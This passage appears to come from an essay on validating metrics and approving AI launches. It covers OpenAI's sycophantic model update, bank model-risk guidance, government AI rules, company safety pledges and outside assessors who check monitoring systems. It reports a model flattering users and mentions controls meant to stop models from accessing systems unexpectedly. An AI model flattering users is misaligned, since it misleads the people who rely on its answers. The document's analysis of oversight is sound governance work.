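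"Slightly off" is too vague for the investigation to test. Someone could ask the testers for the conversations that bothered them, run the same prompts through the old and new versions, and have people compare the answers without knowing which version wrote them. Even that might have led to a discussion of tone, since some testers had complained about it.

It would have been safer to start from the goal. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, and staff had been discussing the risk for some time. An adequate rule might have read:

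Before launch, the owner lists the behaviours that the Model Spec discourages and names the test for each. Where no test exists, the approver either waits for one or signs a statement accepting the gap. Ratings used in training do not count as evidence for launch. An update that combines several changes needs its own review, even if each change has passed alone. If a tester puts a concern in writing, the team delays the launch until someone outside the team has investigated it.

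Under this rule, the entry for sycophancy would have been blank, and the company could not have counted the thumbs-up ratings in the update's favour. The approver could still have launched the update, but only by signing for that gap. Such a rule is easy to write in hindsight, but the next failure may involve a behaviour that the Model Spec doesn't mention, so a company also needs to be able to reverse a launch quickly, as OpenAI did.

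OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality traits as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was a proxy measure or testers' impressions and the A/B results looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model first, and publish known limitations with each update. These changes address the main failure, but the company would still weigh the numbers against testers' impressions, and it did not specify how strong a concern must be to block a launch or who makes the final decision. Its account attributes the original decision only to "we", so outsiders can't tell who overruled the testers.

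### How US banks check their models

US bank regulators call the validator's job *effective challenge*, meaning critical analysis by objective experts who can get a model changed. The idea was central to their 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, and remains in SR 26-2, which replaced it on 17 April 2026 (Federal Reserve, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, 2026). The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, calls for challengers with enough expertise, independence to stay objective, and standing in the organisation to bring about changes. OpenAI's testers had the expertise but could not stop the launch.

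The guidance divides validation into three parts. Validators examine a model's *conceptual soundness*, including its assumptions and the choice of data. In *outcomes analysis*, they compare its outputs with real-world outcomes. *Ongoing monitoring* checks whether the model still works as products, customers and markets change.

Comparing predicted costs with actual costs would not have exposed the problem with the hospital algorithm that used cost as a stand-in for need. But the guidance also calls for checking whether performance suits the model's business use, and it warns that even a sound, accurate model is risky if people misuse it. That warning could have led a careful validator to ask why the hospital was predicting cost at all, though the guidance doesn't require that question.

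A bank generally validates a model before first using it. If it urgently needs the model, it can start using it earlier, provided it tells the people concerned about the limitations and considers controls such as limited use or closer monitoring. Using a model for a new purpose requires further analysis. Both practices would suit AI metrics well.

The new guidance is looser than the old. SR 11-7 called for a review of each model at least once a year, while SR 26-2 lets the timing vary with the model. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell also lists a narrower definition of "model" and a focus on banks with more than $30 billion in assets among the changes. *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, finds that effective challenge and validation generally carry over. However, supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for ignoring the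 guidance, though they can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

SR 26-2 also excludes generative and agentic AI, which the Federal Reserve describes as "novel and rapidly evolving", so it would not apply to a bank's version of the support assistant. The bank's own risk management should still cover the assistant. The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticizes the guidance for leaving bankers to sort out many AI concerns themselves.

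### What governments require

Three sets of government rules go further than the bank guidance in some respects. Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, covers "high-impact" AI in US federal agencies. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making dates from 2019. The EU's AI Act sets its most detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a public benefit.

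| Rules | Who reviews and approves | What they require about the metric |
|---|---|---|
| US banks, SR 26-2 | Objective experts review the model | Sound assumptions and a comparison with real outcomes, though not as an enforceable standard |
| US federal agencies, M-25-21 | Someone who did not build the system reviews it, and an official signs to accept the risk | A stated purpose and expected benefit, supported by metrics or other analysis |
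| Canadian federal agencies | Experts review all but the lowest-impact systems, and senior officials or ministers approve the highest-impact ones | Relevant and accurate data, and reports on whether the system meets the programme's objectives |
| EU high-risk systems | The provider signs a declaration that the system complies, in some cases after an outside body has assessed it | Stated assumptions about what the data measure, tests against metrics chosen in advance, and an explanation of why the metrics are appropriate |

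The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring evidence of validity. Under the Act, the company behind the hospital algorithm would have had to document that it was using cost data to measure need, and someone might then have objected. But most providers of systems for hiring, benefits and similar uses assess their own compliance, so the metric's owner and its validator can work for the same manager. Most of these duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them.

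The US memorandum better separates the reviewer from the official who accepts the risk, but it is less specific about measurement. For example, an agency could cite the number of cases closed as evidence of the expected benefit, and the assessment would look complete unless the reviewer asked what counted as a closed case.

Canada's requirement to report against a programme's objectives is useful because it keeps agencies focused on the goal after launch, though an agency can still choose a poor measure of the objective. None of these rules would normally require the support company to validate its count of closed conversations, since it is a private firm and ordinary customer service is not on the EU's high-risk list.

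### Commitments by AI companies in 2026

In late 2026, six US AI companies agreed to fill some of the roles in a sign-off. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with President Trump on 29 September, agreeing to work with independent auditors who would assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). On 3 December the companies set deadlines, the main ones reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and will announce a process for introducing internal controls. By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum standards for those controls and will aim to have an independent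 board committee review its compliance.

These dates concern people, controls and meetings, not the validity of metrics. The controls are meant to keep models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways, which is a narrow part of safety. The September wording is broader. An auditor assessing whether a system works as its designers intended could ask whether the training rewards and test scores capture that intention, or could take the designers' own tests as the definition of success. GPT-4o's April update would have done well on those tests. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

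OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) sets out safeguards for research, staff use and public release. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage, and the review covers both the model and its safeguards. If the evidence falls short, the company may stop training or withhold the model.

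OpenAI already separated some of the roles for severe risks. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the group reviews one report on what a model can do and another on its safeguards, then judges the remaining risk. The group consists of OpenAI leaders, so it is less independent than an outside validator.

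As reported, the new reviews don't separately require evidence that the tests measure what the company cares about. According to 日本時事新聞, in one of these reviews OpenAI replays records of past coding work before employees get a model, to see how the model tends to behave. This makes the test more like real use, but OpenAI also needs evidence that the behaviour it scores in these replays predicts behaviour in new situations.

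Outside assessors could supply some of that evidence. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes an arrangement under which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce have begun to evaluate the company's models, safeguards and monitoring systems. A monitoring system measures misbehaviour, so checking how much it misses tests its validity. OpenAI also wants developers to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* presents full *safety cases*, or evidence-based arguments about risk, as a long-term aim. A safety case that relied on a test score would have to include a justification for using that score, so it is a natural place to require evidence of validity.

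### Blame, weak validators and stale approvals

Sign-off can put the blame on a junior manager while the executive who set the launch date stays out of the record. The approver therefore has to be senior enough to refuse, and the record should name whoever set the deadline. Sign-off can also leave nobody feeling responsible, because the owner relied on the validator, the validator left the decision to the approver, and the approver trusted them both. Having each person sign a specific statement helps with this.

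Punishing approvers for every failure would make things worse. Someone who approves 20 metrics, each with a 5% chance of being bad, has a 64% chance of approving at least one bad metric. If approving one bad metric ended a career, owners would hide gaps and approvers would demand paperwork to protect themselves. It is fairer to judge approvers on whether the decision was reasonable given what the record contained.

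Validators may also lack power. They often work for the company whose product they check, and the people they annoy may influence their pay. Amsterdam's Participation Council could object to the city's welfare model but could not stop it, and a dissent box on a form would not have changed that. A stronger rule would treat a validator's objection as a refusal unless the approver overrides it in writing and sends a copy to the board. The Federal Reserve tells banks to watch for conflicts of interest between the groups that develop models and those that validate them. It also holds that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review, not on the organisation chart. That is true, but an outsider can check a reporting line much more easily than rigour. The protocols for OpenAI's outside assessors cover dispute resolution, disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods.

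A powerful validator who faces consequences only for approving bad metrics will refuse too many good ones. The company can check for this by testing some of the refused metrics on a small scale, without using them for decisions.

Approval also tends to remain in force after its evidence is out of date. The people who knew the conditions leave, and a number the company approved for monitoring ends up in a bonus scheme. An expiry date helps only if passing it has a consequence, which is why the support assistant goes back to one draft. Renewal can become a formality, so it should require fresh data, and the company should change validators from time to time. A fixed date is less useful when updates are frequent. If the company replaces the underlying model every two months, a six-month approval will usually end early, so the company needs a cheaper test it can repeat for each new model.

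The evidence for these remedies is thin. Bank regulators base their principles on supervisory experience and industry feedback, and OpenAI drew its changes from a single failure. A company can gather some evidence of its own by asking validators to record their estimate of the chance that each metric will fail within six months. If about a fifth of the metrics given a 20% chance of failure do fail, the approver has good reason to rely on the validators' estimates. If the failures are unrelated to the estimates, the company needs different validators or better tests.
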